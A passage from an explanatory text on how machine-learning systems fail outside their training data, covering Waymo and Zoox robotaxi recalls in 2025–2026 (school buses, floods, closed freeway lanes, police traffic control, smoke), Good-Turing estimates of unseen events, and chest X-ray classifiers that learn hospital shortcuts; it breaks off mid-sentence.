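The NTSB, which had investigated the Tempe crash, also opened an inquiry. Its preliminary account of one incident, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), contains the best public evidence about what went wrong after the update.

At about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, in clear weather and daylight, a school bus stopped to pick up students on East Oltorf Street in Austin. The street has two through lanes in each direction and no divider. The bus had its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An unoccupied Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three passenger vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

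The Waymo car contacted remote assistance, where a person working remotely gives a driverless car information or advice. The car's prompt read "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle passed the bus before the answer came. A remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the car drove on while the stop arms were still out. The vehicle behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and there was no crash.

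The car stopped without help, so it had not simply missed the bus. Its question was whether the bus's signals were active, and the November update depends on the answer. The update keeps a car in place only if the software treats the signals as active, so a better ranking of priorities doesn't help once the software or the remote assistant has classified them as off. NHTSA had already asked about this step a month earlier. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent on December 3, it asked Waymo to explain the role of remote assistance and the criteria the car or the assistant uses to decide that the car may pass a stopped bus.

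The prompt suggests that the software had low confidence in its reading of the signals, though it may be a routine check that every car makes before it moves. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause or explained why the assistant answered incorrectly. If the software did have low confidence, it flagged the uncertainty and waited for a human to resolve it, which Uber's system never did in Tempe.

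### Appearances, interactions and priorities

Three explanations of the violations remain, and each requires a different fix. The training data may have lacked some of the ways a school bus can look when it is signalling. The data may have included enough pictures of buses but too few interactions, such as a bus loading children while other cars pass it. Or the software may have interpreted the scene correctly but prioritized its goals wrongly.

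Wrong priorities are the best-supported explanation for the events that Waymo tied to the recall. Waymo described that fault itself, the timing fits the software release, and a company has no obvious reason to invent a design error. A gap in interaction data may also have contributed, since those priorities did harm only because the prediction method misjudged what a loading bus would do. Waymo has not disclosed what data it used to develop that method, so nobody outside the company can check.

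The events after November 17 look different. The January question suggests that the cars had trouble recognizing the signals, and Waymo's decision to record "light patterns" suggests that its engineers suspected this too. Koopman's videos of cars that never slow are also consistent with this. The most plausible explanation for at least some of the later violations is therefore appearances missing from the training data, a gap that data collected in a parking lot can fill. The evidence is suggestive at best, since it consists of one prompt, one choice of what to record and a set of videos filmed from outside the car.

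There is less direct evidence for missing interactions as a separate cause. On January 12, three vehicles drove between the Waymo car and the bus and could have briefly blocked the car's view of the bus. A system that has learned from how people drive might also take moving traffic as a sign that the bus's signals are off. Neither effect appears in the NTSB's account. To test for them, Waymo would need recordings from real stops, or a staged scene with moving cars and people acting as passengers.

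### Which counts agree

News reports give several vehicle counts. NHTSA's figure of 2,000 in October 2025 was an estimate. Waymo's recall covered 3,067 driving systems, one for each car that could drive itself without a human and had received the faulty software. When NHTSA looked at the issue again in November 2026, it counted 2,895 vehicles. *NHTSA Opens Probe Into Effectiveness Of Waymo School Bus Recall* (RTTNews, 2026) gave 2,895 as the number Waymo had updated a year before, which conflicts with the company's filing. My guess is that the other 172 cars had more likely left the fleet by November 2026.

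The incident counts differ mainly because they stop at different dates.

| Who counted | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, citations it linked to the filed fault | September 25 to November 14, 2025 | 12 |
| Austin school district | Start of school year to November 20, 2025 | 19 |
| Austin school district | Start of school year to December 5, 2025 | 20 |
| Austin school district | Start of school year to mid-January 2026 | 24 |
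| Atlanta public schools | Up to December 5, 2025 | 6 |
| Atlanta public schools | May 2025 to January 2026 | 9 |

The Austin figures are consistent. The violation on December 1 was the 20th, and four more on December 11, 13 and 19 and January 12 bring the total to 24. The NTSB lists another on January 14, involving a bus on a special-needs route, which would make 25. The figures for December 5 come from CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software*. Reports in November 2026 still gave the year-old counts of 19 for Austin and six for Atlanta.

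### Whether the update worked

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a recall query, a review of whether a recall's remedy was adequate. The agency said it did so because "a majority of incidents" had occurred after the date of the remedy, as quoted in *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (Engadget, 2026). It has withheld the total, according to *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

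The incidents the school districts reported would not make up that majority on their own. By late January 2026 the districts had together reported 33, and only about eight appear to have happened after November 17. NHTSA must know of many others, perhaps from other cities, later months or Waymo's own files. It had asked the company for every alleged instance, whether or not the police had issued a citation.

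The update may have reduced the rate of incidents even though most of them came after it, because the faulty software was on the road for about two months and the period since the update is close to a year. If there were ten incidents in the first eight weeks and eleven in the next fifty, for example, most would have come after the update, but the weekly rate would have fallen by more than 80%. NHTSA's finding does show that violations continued, and the query is meant to find out why.

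The improvement in Austin was modest at first. The district and the NTSB together list six violations in the eight weeks after November 20, about half the earlier weekly rate, and schools were closed for part of that time. The improvement later seems to have become much larger. Waymo said in Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) that it had received no citations since March. At the earlier rate of 1.5 a week, Austin alone would have had about 30 in the roughly 20 school weeks between the end of March and early November, so the absence of any cannot be due to chance.

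However, this claim comes from Waymo and covers only citations. A car can pass a bus without being cited if the bus has no camera, and the September event that Waymo listed first in its chronology didn't lead to a citation. It is also unclear from the figure what helped. Waymo could have used the parking-lot recordings to update its software by March. It may also have changed its instructions to remote assistants, or kept its cars away from bus routes at certain hours.

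### Comparisons with human drivers

When Waymo announced the recall, it said its November update had raised performance "to a level better than human drivers in this important area", as the Las Vegas Review-Journal reported in *Waymo issuing recall over safety concerns involving school buses* (2025). By January it was making the weaker claim that it was "invested in demonstrating exceptional driving performance" around school buses, and Koopman pointed out that investing in something is different from having achieved it. Waymo added that its cars had 12 times fewer crashes with injuries to pedestrians than human drivers. Even if that is correct, it is an average over all driving, and as in the snowy-sign example, the average can be good even if the cars fail at school buses. Koopman's standard is that a robotaxi should be at least as safe as a careful and competent human in each specific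 situation.

He also tried to compare the two directly. Waymo had about 200 cars in Austin and 24 violations, or 12 for every 100 cars. The district had issued more than 7,000 violations to vehicles of all kinds, which he equated to roughly 1% of local drivers. This comparison is unfair to Waymo, because a robotaxi spends far more of the day on the road than a private car and so encounters more buses. The right measure is violations per encounter with a stopped bus. In December 2025, NHTSA asked how often each car had encountered one, and the answer would help settle the question more than any figure published so far.

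Human drivers look better on repeat offences. According to the district's police, about 98% of drivers cited in the first semester did not receive a second citation. Waymo's cars in Austin share their software, so in this respect the fleet resembles a single driver who kept offending after two dozen citations. But shared software also means that one successful repair corrects every car.

Koopman thinks Waymo should have acted without waiting for a repair. Once the incidents began to accumulate, he says, it should have excluded stopped school buses from its operating conditions (the roads, times and situations in which it lets its cars drive) until it had shown that the cars could handle them. The district's demand would have done this by suspending service during set hours, about eight every school day. Koopman also suggests narrower measures. Districts publish their stops and schedules,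 and Austin has had an app that tracks its school buses since 2016, so Waymo could route its cars around the buses.

His simplest proposal is to treat every stopped school bus as if it were loading, whatever its lights seem to show. The car on East Oltorf Street would then have stayed where it was, with no need to send a query about the signals. Some cars would wait unnecessarily behind parked buses, and they would eventually need a way to detect that it was safe to leave.

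## Robotaxi recalls of 2026: closed lanes, floods and smoke

Waymo filed four recalls with NHTSA between May and November 2026, and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, filed one in July. None of the five required a visit to a garage. Both companies own their fleets, so they can send the cars new software or change where and when the cars drive. Waymo had earlier declined to take its cars off Austin's roads during the hours when school buses were running, but in 2026 it set similar limits several times after its cars had driven into floodwater and into closed freeway lanes.

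The short recall reports describe what a car detected and what the company changed afterwards. Waymo left the official form's space for the cause of the defect blank in its flood and construction-zone reports, and Zoox left it blank in its smoke report, so any link to the training data is an inference.

### A flood that the car detected

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going, as Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The flood swept it away, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*.

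The car had enough information to slow down, so it failed mainly in how it responded. Slowing is sensible for most uncertain hazards because it gives the car more time to stop and makes any collision less severe. It helps much less with deep water, which can stall or float a car even at walking pace.

A simple comparison of costs shows how cautious a car should be here. Let $p$ be the probability that the water is too deep, $C_f$ the cost of driving into deep water and $C_s$ the cost of stopping for a harmless puddle. Stopping is the better choice when

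$$p\,C_f > (1-p)\,C_s, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{C_s}{C_s + C_f}$$

If driving into deep water is 100 times as bad as a needless stop, the car should stop whenever the probability $p$ that the water is deep is above 1/101, or about 1%. Waymo hasn't published how its planner weighs these two errors, but the car's estimate of $p$ is presumably well above 1% when it classes water as "potentially untraversable".

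On the day of the accident, Waymo used weather-related controls and new map data to keep its cars off faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. Four days later it decided to recall all 3,791 of its driverless cars. These road restrictions were still the only remedy on May 11, when NHTSA told Waymo in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) that it had to submit an amended report describing the permanent repair.

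Later in the year, CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reported that Waymo had also paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets. The April limits applied to faster roads, and the cars in May may have been on slower ones, so these incidents don't prove that the limits failed on the roads they covered.

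### Thirteen cars in construction zones

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. Within a year, its cars had driven into closed parts of freeways at least 24 times. Waymo listed the dates of these incidents up to July in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, an article in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong, gives the October and November dates from Waymo's later filing, 26E086.

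| 2026 | What happened | What Waymo did |
|---|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | Six cars drove past ramp-closure signs in Phoenix | Restricted freeway driving until it had changed how it handled closures |
| May 18 | Seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the Bay Area | Restricted freeway driving again |
| June 16 to 29 | No events reported | Updated the software and resumed freeway driving from June 25 |
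| October 1 to November 6 | Eight cars entered closed freeway lanes | Narrowed the operating conditions on November 6 |
| November 9 | Three more cars entered closed lanes | Narrowed them further on November 10 and 11 |

In Phoenix, the cars did not recognize the signs. The construction was planned, so Waymo could have known about it without relying on the cars' cameras. Its first response was to improve what it calls awareness of freeway closures. That would not necessarily help a car that encounters a closure missing from its data or has to interpret a row of cones itself.

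Waymo said that in the Bay Area events, its software put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognize the construction zone, or both. If the priorities were wrong, a car might have recognized the closure and still used the empty lane to avoid something else. If recognition failed, the car could have detected every cone without registering that the row closed the lane, as a human driver would have understood. It could then have steered between the cones, which were far enough apart for a car to fit through.

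CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* includes passenger Elliot Slade's account of a ride in May. He said the car sped up among merging lanes, construction signs and flashing lights while police chased it, then left the freeway for a residential neighborhood. His account fits either explanation, since the software could have sped up to move away from a perceived hazard or because it treated the road as open.

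Waymo recalled 3,871 cars in June to update their software. The update was meant to help the cars recognize construction zones better and prioritize them over other freeway hazards. It also slowed a car that detected it might already be in a zone, which limits the harm if the car recognizes the zone late. Waymo improved how the cars respond to emergency vehicles in these zones and gave its remote assistants more ways to help a car that had entered one.

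Waymo's amended filing gives June 25 as the date the cars returned to freeways, while Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* gave no date beyond "the summer". The last cars received the update on June 29, and Waymo did not state whether cars without it stayed off freeways for those four days. The sources also differ slightly on when the repair began. The first version of that filing, an NHTSA report dated June 17, describes the remedy as still to come, as does the agency's letter of that day, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026). Waymo later dated the start of the rollout to June 16. The agency was probably working from a report Waymo had submitted on June 12.

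### Closed lanes again

No events from the fourteen weeks after June 25 have been publicly reported, so the update may well have helped. Then eight cars entered closed lanes in 37 days, about three every two weeks.

Part of the explanation may be that the June repair was too narrow. It dealt with construction zones, but the November recall concerns any closed freeway lane, according to NHTSA's summary in *Waymo отзывает в США почти 4,5 тысячи автоматизированных автомобилей* (2026), a report by the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ. Tiền Phong lists lanes closed with cones, patrol vehicles or work vehicles. Software that has learned what a construction zone looks like may not recognize a lane that two police cars have closed after a crash. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the three cars on November 9 drove into a construction zone marked with cones, which the June update was meant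 to handle.

The cars may also have encountered more closures because Waymo added freeway service in Austin in September. Or a later software release may have weakened the June repair, as the August 2025 release had disturbed the cars' behavior around school buses. Waymo hasn't published enough information to choose between these explanations.

In one November incident, a Waymo car tried to pass a traffic break that the California Highway Patrol was running on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. In a traffic break, patrol cars with their lights on weave slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back, usually so that crews can remove debris or deal with an accident ahead. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that the car drove briefly on the shoulder before police blocked it.

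The traffic break is arguably the most out-of-distribution of the freeway events. Patrol cars close the road by their movement alone, without cones, signs or a fixed location. This combination of familiar elements is rare. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan writes that his first traffic break confused him too. He slowed down anyway because he knew what police cars are for, and reasoned that an officer swerving with lights on probably did not want him to speed up.

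### Keeping the cars away

A limit on operating conditions can prevent a failure without improving the car's vision or planning at all. The number of closed lanes that a fleet enters each week is roughly

$$\text{entries} = n \times q \times f$$

where $n$ is the number of freeway trips, $q$ the average number of closures encountered per trip, and $f$ the chance that the car enters a closure it encounters. Software updates lower $f$. Operating limits lower $q$, or $n$ if the company abandons freeways altogether. They can take effect the same day, as they did after the flood in San Antonio, whereas the construction-zone software took four weeks to reach its first cars.

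But a limit works only if somebody knows where the hazard will be. Rain forecasts and maps of low-lying roads give some warning of floods, and highway agencies schedule most major roadworks. A limit based on this information will miss closures that start early, move or are never put on the schedule, and cars may also handle those closures worst.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fleet meets 100 closures a week, 90 on a published schedule and ten improvised, and enters one of each kind. A limit that keeps the fleet away from every scheduled closure would remove 90% of the encounters but only half of the entries.

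This may be what happened on November 9. Tiền Phong reports that Waymo had narrowed its operating conditions three days earlier to make encounters with closed lanes less likely. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) separately said that the November incidents came despite an earlier restriction, so the restriction does seem to have come first. It is less clear why it failed, because Waymo hasn't disclosed which roads or hours it excluded on November 6. Waymo may not have known about the closure, or the closure may have been on a road that it still considered safe.

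Three entries in one day don't show that the limit had no effect, even though that is a higher rate than eight in five weeks. According to the DMV, three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, probably in the three events of November 9. If all three entered the same closure, the limit failed at one place, and the cars repeated the mistake because they run the same software.

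California's order took effect on November 11. The DMV called Waymo's driverless freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" and banned them on every freeway in the state. It will review the ban once Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* reported that the order also covers testing. Waymo told CBS News that it would continue freeway tests with a specialist behind the wheel, which is consistent with that report if the order applies only to cars without a human driver.

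Waymo suspended freeway service in its other markets a week after the order, and on November 19 it filed the recall, which covers 4,488 cars. On November 30, Rivers reported that Waymo's cars were still off freeways and that the company was still working on the software. The Los Angeles Times counted the suspension as Waymo's second freeway pause, after the one in May. Waymo's filing also describes restrictions in April, which may have been narrower than a full pause, so November was at least the third time the company had limited freeway driving because of closures.

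### An officer hidden by passing cars

On the same day, Waymo filed another recall, 26E087, for the same 4,488 cars. It followed a crash on May 8 at an intersection where police were directing traffic by hand. The car recognized and obeyed an officer's signal to stop, but crossing traffic then blocked its view of the officer. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, the car moved forward once the intersection looked clear and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

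The software correctly recognized a hand signal, a hard task for a vision system, but then stopped following it. Uber's software also lost information it already had when it discarded Elaine Herzberg's earlier positions in Tempe.

More pictures of officers would probably not have helped. If training data played a part, it lacked sequences of events, such as an officer who signals stop, disappears behind a truck and reappears with the signal unchanged. Such a sequence can be missing even if each part is common, as with the cow on a beach. Waymo might also have added a rule that a stop signal remains in force until someone cancels it. It hasn't disclosed which method it used.

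The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* confirms that Waymo began sending out the update in mid-September and finished on November 6, almost six months after the crash. Operating limits would have been a poor substitute in the meantime, because police can take over an intersection within minutes of a collision or a failed traffic light, often with no schedule for a company to consult. Waymo linked only this collision to the defect, but it has not published how many cars moved off too early without hitting anything.

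### Smoke without cones

On June 20 in Las Vegas (Quartz, 2026), an empty Zoox vehicle encountered heavy smoke that hid an active fire scene, where nobody had put out cones yet. Zoox reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) that the vehicle entered the scene, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. It reversed with guidance from a remote employee, and firefighters then placed cones across two of the three through lanes.

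Zoox said its software may not detect and respond to heavy smoke. The failure therefore came at an earlier stage than in San Antonio, where the car had detected the water. The hard braking suggests that the Zoox vehicle reacted only when it was close to whatever lay behind the smoke. Zoox said its update "enhances" the software's existing ability to detect smoke, so the training data may have included smoke, but too little that was this thick. The failure could also have come from a threshold that developers had raised to stop the car from braking for harmless steam.

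Zoox strengthened its measures for keeping cars away from active fires, then updated all 105 of its vehicles by July 15. Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026) reported that the top US auto safety official had warned a week earlier of a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other first responders. The traffic break in San Francisco and the hidden officer both fit that pattern. Emergencies are hard for such cars because the people in charge suspend the usual traffic rules, often before any cones or signs are in place.

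After reviewing its records, Zoox said that this was the only such event in its history. That is weak evidence that such events are rare, because after a single event the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a fortieth of the observed rate to more than five times as high. Single events are more informative when a company counts all of them together.

### Estimating how much is still unseen

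The recalls fixed, or tried to fix, problems that had already appeared. A company would also like to know how many kinds of problem have yet to appear, and a simple formula gives an estimate. I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing.

Suppose that a fleet has made $N$ trips and that engineers have sorted them by what happened, with all the ordinary trips forming one very large kind. Let $N_1$ be the number of kinds that have occurred exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate is

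$$P(\text{next trip is of an unseen kind}) \approx \frac{N_1}{N}$$

The reason is that a trip would have surprised someone who had seen only the other $N-1$ trips if none of them was of the same kind. This is true only of the $N_1$ trips whose kind occurred once, so the share of surprises is $N_1/N$. If the next trip comes from the same mix of situations, its chance of being a surprise should be about the same.

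The algebra gives the same answer. If kind $k$ has probability $p_k$ on each trip, then the expected chance that the next trip is of an unseen kind is

$$\sum_k p_k(1-p_k)^N$$

because the kind must be absent from all $N$ earlier trips and then occur. The expected number of kinds seen exactly once is $\sum_k N p_k (1-p_k)^{N-1}$. Divided by $N$, this becomes $\sum_k p_k (1-p_k)^{N-1}$, which is almost identical to the sum above. Nobody needs to know the individual probabilities, or even how many kinds exist.

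Suppose a hypothetical fleet has recorded 20 kinds of event exactly once each in a million trips. The chance that the next trip brings a new kind of event is then 1 in 50,000. At 500,000 trips a week, close to the volume that Waymo reported in November 2026, about 10 new kinds would turn up every week. This figure is slightly too high, because a new kind stops being new after its first appearance. The first correction subtracts a quarter of the number of kinds seen exactly twice, so if there were eight of those, the estimate would fall to about 8.

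Most of these events would be harmless, since a car can respond properly to something it has never encountered. The estimate measures how often new events occur, and finding out how often they lead to failure requires a separate test. Still, the estimate explains why even an experienced fleet keeps encountering new events. If the fleet doubled its experience with another million trips, and the number of kinds of event seen only once rose to 30, the chance of something new would fall only from 20 in a million to 15 in a million.

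The estimate depends heavily on how engineers define a kind of event. If they count ramp closures, coned lanes and police roadblocks as three kinds rather than one ("closed road"), more kinds appear only once in the record, and the predicted number of surprises rises. Narrow definitions are safer, because using a broad one means assuming that a car that handles one closure will handle the others, and the autumn events give reason to doubt that.

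Expansion is a more serious problem because the formula assumes that future trips come from the same mix as past ones. A fleet's first million trips on city streets include no closed freeway lanes. Suppose the company in the example now sends a tenth of its 500,000 weekly trips onto freeways, and one freeway trip in 5,000 meets something new. That adds 10 surprises a week, roughly doubling the total, and no one could have predicted the increase from the city record. Waymo expanded this way several times, adding freeway service in three metropolitan areas in November 2025, in Miami in May 2026 and in Austin that September. A new city's weather or local customs can have the same effect, as can a change of season in an old one.

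The formula also treats trips as independent, but the freeway events came in groups of five, seven and three, each on a single day. If the software misreads a closure, it can make the same mistake in every car that passes. A company could keep a separate count for each city and type of road, starting from zero whenever it adds a new city or road type. The first estimates would be rough, but they would be based on driving in the conditions they describe.

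### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's crash statistics look excellent despite these incidents. In June 2026, Waymo claimed on its safety page that its cars had 92% fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries than human drivers, and 92% fewer crashes with pedestrians, Engadget reported. By September, it claimed 95% fewer serious crashes, according to Rivers.

The Los Angeles Times independently analyzed federal data and found that Waymo's crashes per million miles were falling. Crashes in Los Angeles tripled in 2025, but Waymo also put more cars on the road there. If the rate per mile fell in Los Angeles too, the distance driven must have more than tripled. The analysis supports the claim that Waymo's cars are improving, but it doesn't test the 92% or 95% figures, which depend on the human drivers and roads Waymo chose for comparison. Serious cases remain under investigation, including one from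 January in which a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica. NHTSA and the NTSB opened inquiries into that crash.

A robotaxi fleet can have a good crash record and still make frequent mistakes at closed lanes. Waymo said that none of the eleven events in October and November involved a collision or an injury, so they add nothing to its crash statistics. They were also rare relative to all its driving. At half a million trips a week, the fleet made about 2.6 million trips between October 1 and November 6, or one closed-lane event for every 330,000 trips. The rate per freeway trip must be higher, and the rate per closure encountered higher still, but Waymo has published neither.

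Hogan thinks Waymo's cars avoid collisions well enough that the traffic-break incident probably wouldn't have ended very badly. He still supports the pause, because police and road workers rely on closed roads being empty. However, if Waymo's cars are much safer than human drivers on open freeways, a total ban could cause more injuries by moving passengers into ordinary cars than the occasional entry into a closed lane would.

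Settling this would require an estimate of how often entering a closed lane leads to a collision, and eleven entries are too few to provide one. Even if the entries were independent, eleven without a collision would be compatible with a collision risk of up to about 24% per entry. At the autumn's rate of three entries every two weeks, a 24% risk would mean a collision roughly every three weeks.

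## Chest X-ray classifiers that fail at a new hospital

Hospitals and universities have published hundreds of thousands of chest X-rays, so researchers can train a classifier on images from one hospital, test it on images from another, and examine which parts of the image it used. Their experiments show that combining images from several sources can create a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label only in the training data.

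### Tests across three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used X-rays from three American hospital systems. The National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH) supplied 112,120 images, Mount Sinai Hospital 42,396 and the Indiana University network 3,807. Signs of pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, but in only 1.2% of those from NIH and 1.0% from Indiana. Most of Mount Sinai's X-rays were of inpatients too ill to travel to the radiology department. Its criteria for a positive label were also looser, requiring only that the radiologist's report mention pneumonia as a possibility.

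The team trained one convolutional network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, then tested each on patients it had not seen. They measured the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a random patient with pneumonia gets a higher score than a random patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

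| Trained on | AUROC at NIH | AUROC at Mount Sinai | AUROC on both pooled | AUROC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The networks trained at only one of the two large hospitals did worse at the other. Their results on Indiana's X-rays were not significantly different from their results at the hospital where they were trained, but only 39 of Indiana's X-rays showed pneumonia, so the test could have missed a real drop.

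The network trained on both hospitals was much better at ranking the pooled test patients, scoring 0.931, but it was not noticeably better at finding pneumonia in either hospital's patients. When the team tested it on one hospital at a time, it did about as well as the networks trained at that hospital alone.

### How a hospital marker raises the score

Suppose that 30% of patients at hospital A and 1% of patients at hospital B have pneumonia, and that a test set contains 1,000 patients from each. A model detects only a marker in the corner of the X-ray that identifies the hospital. It gives every patient at A a score of 30% and every patient at B a score of 1%.

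Hospital A has 300 patients with pneumonia and 700 without, and hospital B has 10 with and 990 without. There are 310 × 1,690 = 523,900 ways to pair a patient who has pneumonia with one who doesn't. The model ranks 300 × 990 = 297,000 of these pairs correctly, because the patient with pneumonia is at A and the other is at B. In another 219,900 pairs, both patients are at the same hospital and tie, which counts as half a success. The model ranks the remaining 7,000 pairs incorrectly, because the patient with pneumonia is at B and the other is at A.

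$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{297{,}000 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 219{,}900}{523{,}900} \approx 0.78$$

Within either hospital, the model gives every patient the same score, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5. A doctor at hospital A already knows which hospital the patient is in, so the model adds no information.

Zech and colleagues did the same calculation with their own data. Ranking the pooled patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate gave an AUROC of 0.861. This is higher than in the example partly because NIH, which had little pneumonia, supplied 2.6 times as many test images as Mount Sinai, so nearly three quarters of the pairs were a sick patient from Mount Sinai and a healthy one from NIH.

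The researchers trained a network to identify the hospital from an X-ray, and it was right for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. One strong cue was the metal token that technicians place in the field of view to mark the patient's left or right side, since its style varies by hospital. But the network could also identify the hospital without the token. When the researchers divided NIH images into a grid of 49 squares, an average of about 36 squares per image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Differences in image processing or compression could leave identifying traces across the whole image.

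### Changing the pneumonia rates on purpose

These results show that a network could use the hospital as a shortcut. To test whether it would, Zech and colleagues built five training sets, each with 10,000 patients from NIH and 10,000 from Mount Sinai. The overall pneumonia rate was 5% in every set, and the sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUROC on both pooled | AUROC at Indiana |
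|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more pneumonia rates differed between NIH and Mount Sinai, the better the network did on pooled test images from the two hospitals. This also held when NIH had nearly all the pneumonia cases, the reverse of the real pattern, so the gain can't be due to Mount Sinai's patients actually being sicker. When the two hospitals had equal pneumonia rates, the network did about as well on images from Indiana as on the pooled test images.

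The evidence that unequal rates made the networks worse at a new hospital is weaker. All four unbalanced networks scored lower at Indiana than the balanced one, but the margins of error overlap because Indiana had so few pneumonia cases. The network trained on all the data from both hospitals, with their natural and very unequal rates, also scored highest at Indiana of the three in the first table. Pooling may well have helped it by supplying more images. The clearest harm was that the pooled test result was misleading, since the network scored 0.931 on that test but only 0.815 at Indiana.

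X-rays can differ systematically even between departments of the same hospital. At Mount Sinai, a neural network correctly identified whether each of 6,254 portable X-rays came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department. The two units used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images had inverted colors, which the researchers noticed only after looking through the images. Pneumonia rates also differed, at 41.1% on the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department.

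### COVID-19 detectors trained on two sources

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported that their networks could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. Images of the new disease were scarce, so the groups typically took positive and negative cases from separate collections. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reconstructed this approach in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. They took 408 positive X-rays from a GitHub repository, compiled from figures in scientific papers and from websites, and negative ones from the NIH collection.

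In the earlier example, hospital A would now have a disease rate of 100% and hospital B a rate of zero. A network could then reach an AUROC of 1 using any feature that distinguishes the two hospitals, without learning what the disease looks like.

The networks did very well on held-out images from the same two sources, but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, so this presumably means they lost half of the margin above 0.5, such as a fall from 0.98 to 0.74. The researchers then trained networks on the Valencia images, expecting them to contain fewer shortcuts because both classes came from one region. These networks also did well on images from their own source and poorly on images from elsewhere. The Valencia negatives came from a single hospital and the positives from several, and the two collections covered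 different periods.

The team considered other explanations, but simpler networks had the same gap. So did networks tested only on positive X-rays in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. This rules out normal-looking lungs in many infected patients as the only reason the outside test was harder.

To find out what the networks used instead, the researchers made saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influence the output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also often highlighted the left-right markers, arrows left over from published figures, the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart, none of which radiologists routinely use to assess COVID-19.

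Because such maps can mislead, the team also edited images directly. When they swapped the left-right markers between the X-rays of a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative patient, the negative patient's predicted log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million. Moving another patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they tended to appear in positive images, multiplied the odds by about 700. Swapping or moving random patches of the same size rarely had as large an effect.

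DeGrave told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that doctors probably used such models rarely or never, since they usually diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test. Several hospitals had at least one of the models he criticized, COVID-Net, but it was unclear whether they used it for patient care or only for research.

### A shortcut made by curation

People chose the image sources in both studies, and no single image caused the problem. NIH X-rays and figures from medical journals are good examples of patients without and with COVID-19, respectively. The shortcut appeared only when researchers combined the two sources, so nobody could have found it by checking the images one at a time.

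More careful curation can avoid some of these shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that test whether a single property, such as sharpness or contrast, is enough to separate a dataset's positive and negative images. Both properties worked as shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public collection of COVID-19 X-rays that computer scientists had assembled, but neither did in three collections curated by medical professionals. Those three collections could still contain shortcuts that the researchers didn't test for.

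The mistake was still occurring in late 2026. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* (2026) uses a public tumor-detection dataset of brain scans, in which almost all of the scans without a tumor come from one source.

### Balancing, removing and testing

The most direct remedy is to include the same proportion of sick patients from every hospital. Knowing the hospital then doesn't help predict the label, so a model that detects only the hospital has an AUROC of 0.5 even on pooled data. But this can mean discarding a lot of data. Zech and colleagues' balanced set used 500 patients with pneumonia from each hospital, although Mount Sinai had more than 14,000 X-rays that showed it.

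Developers can instead keep every image and change how much each one counts in training. An image with label $y$ from hospital $s$ gets the weight

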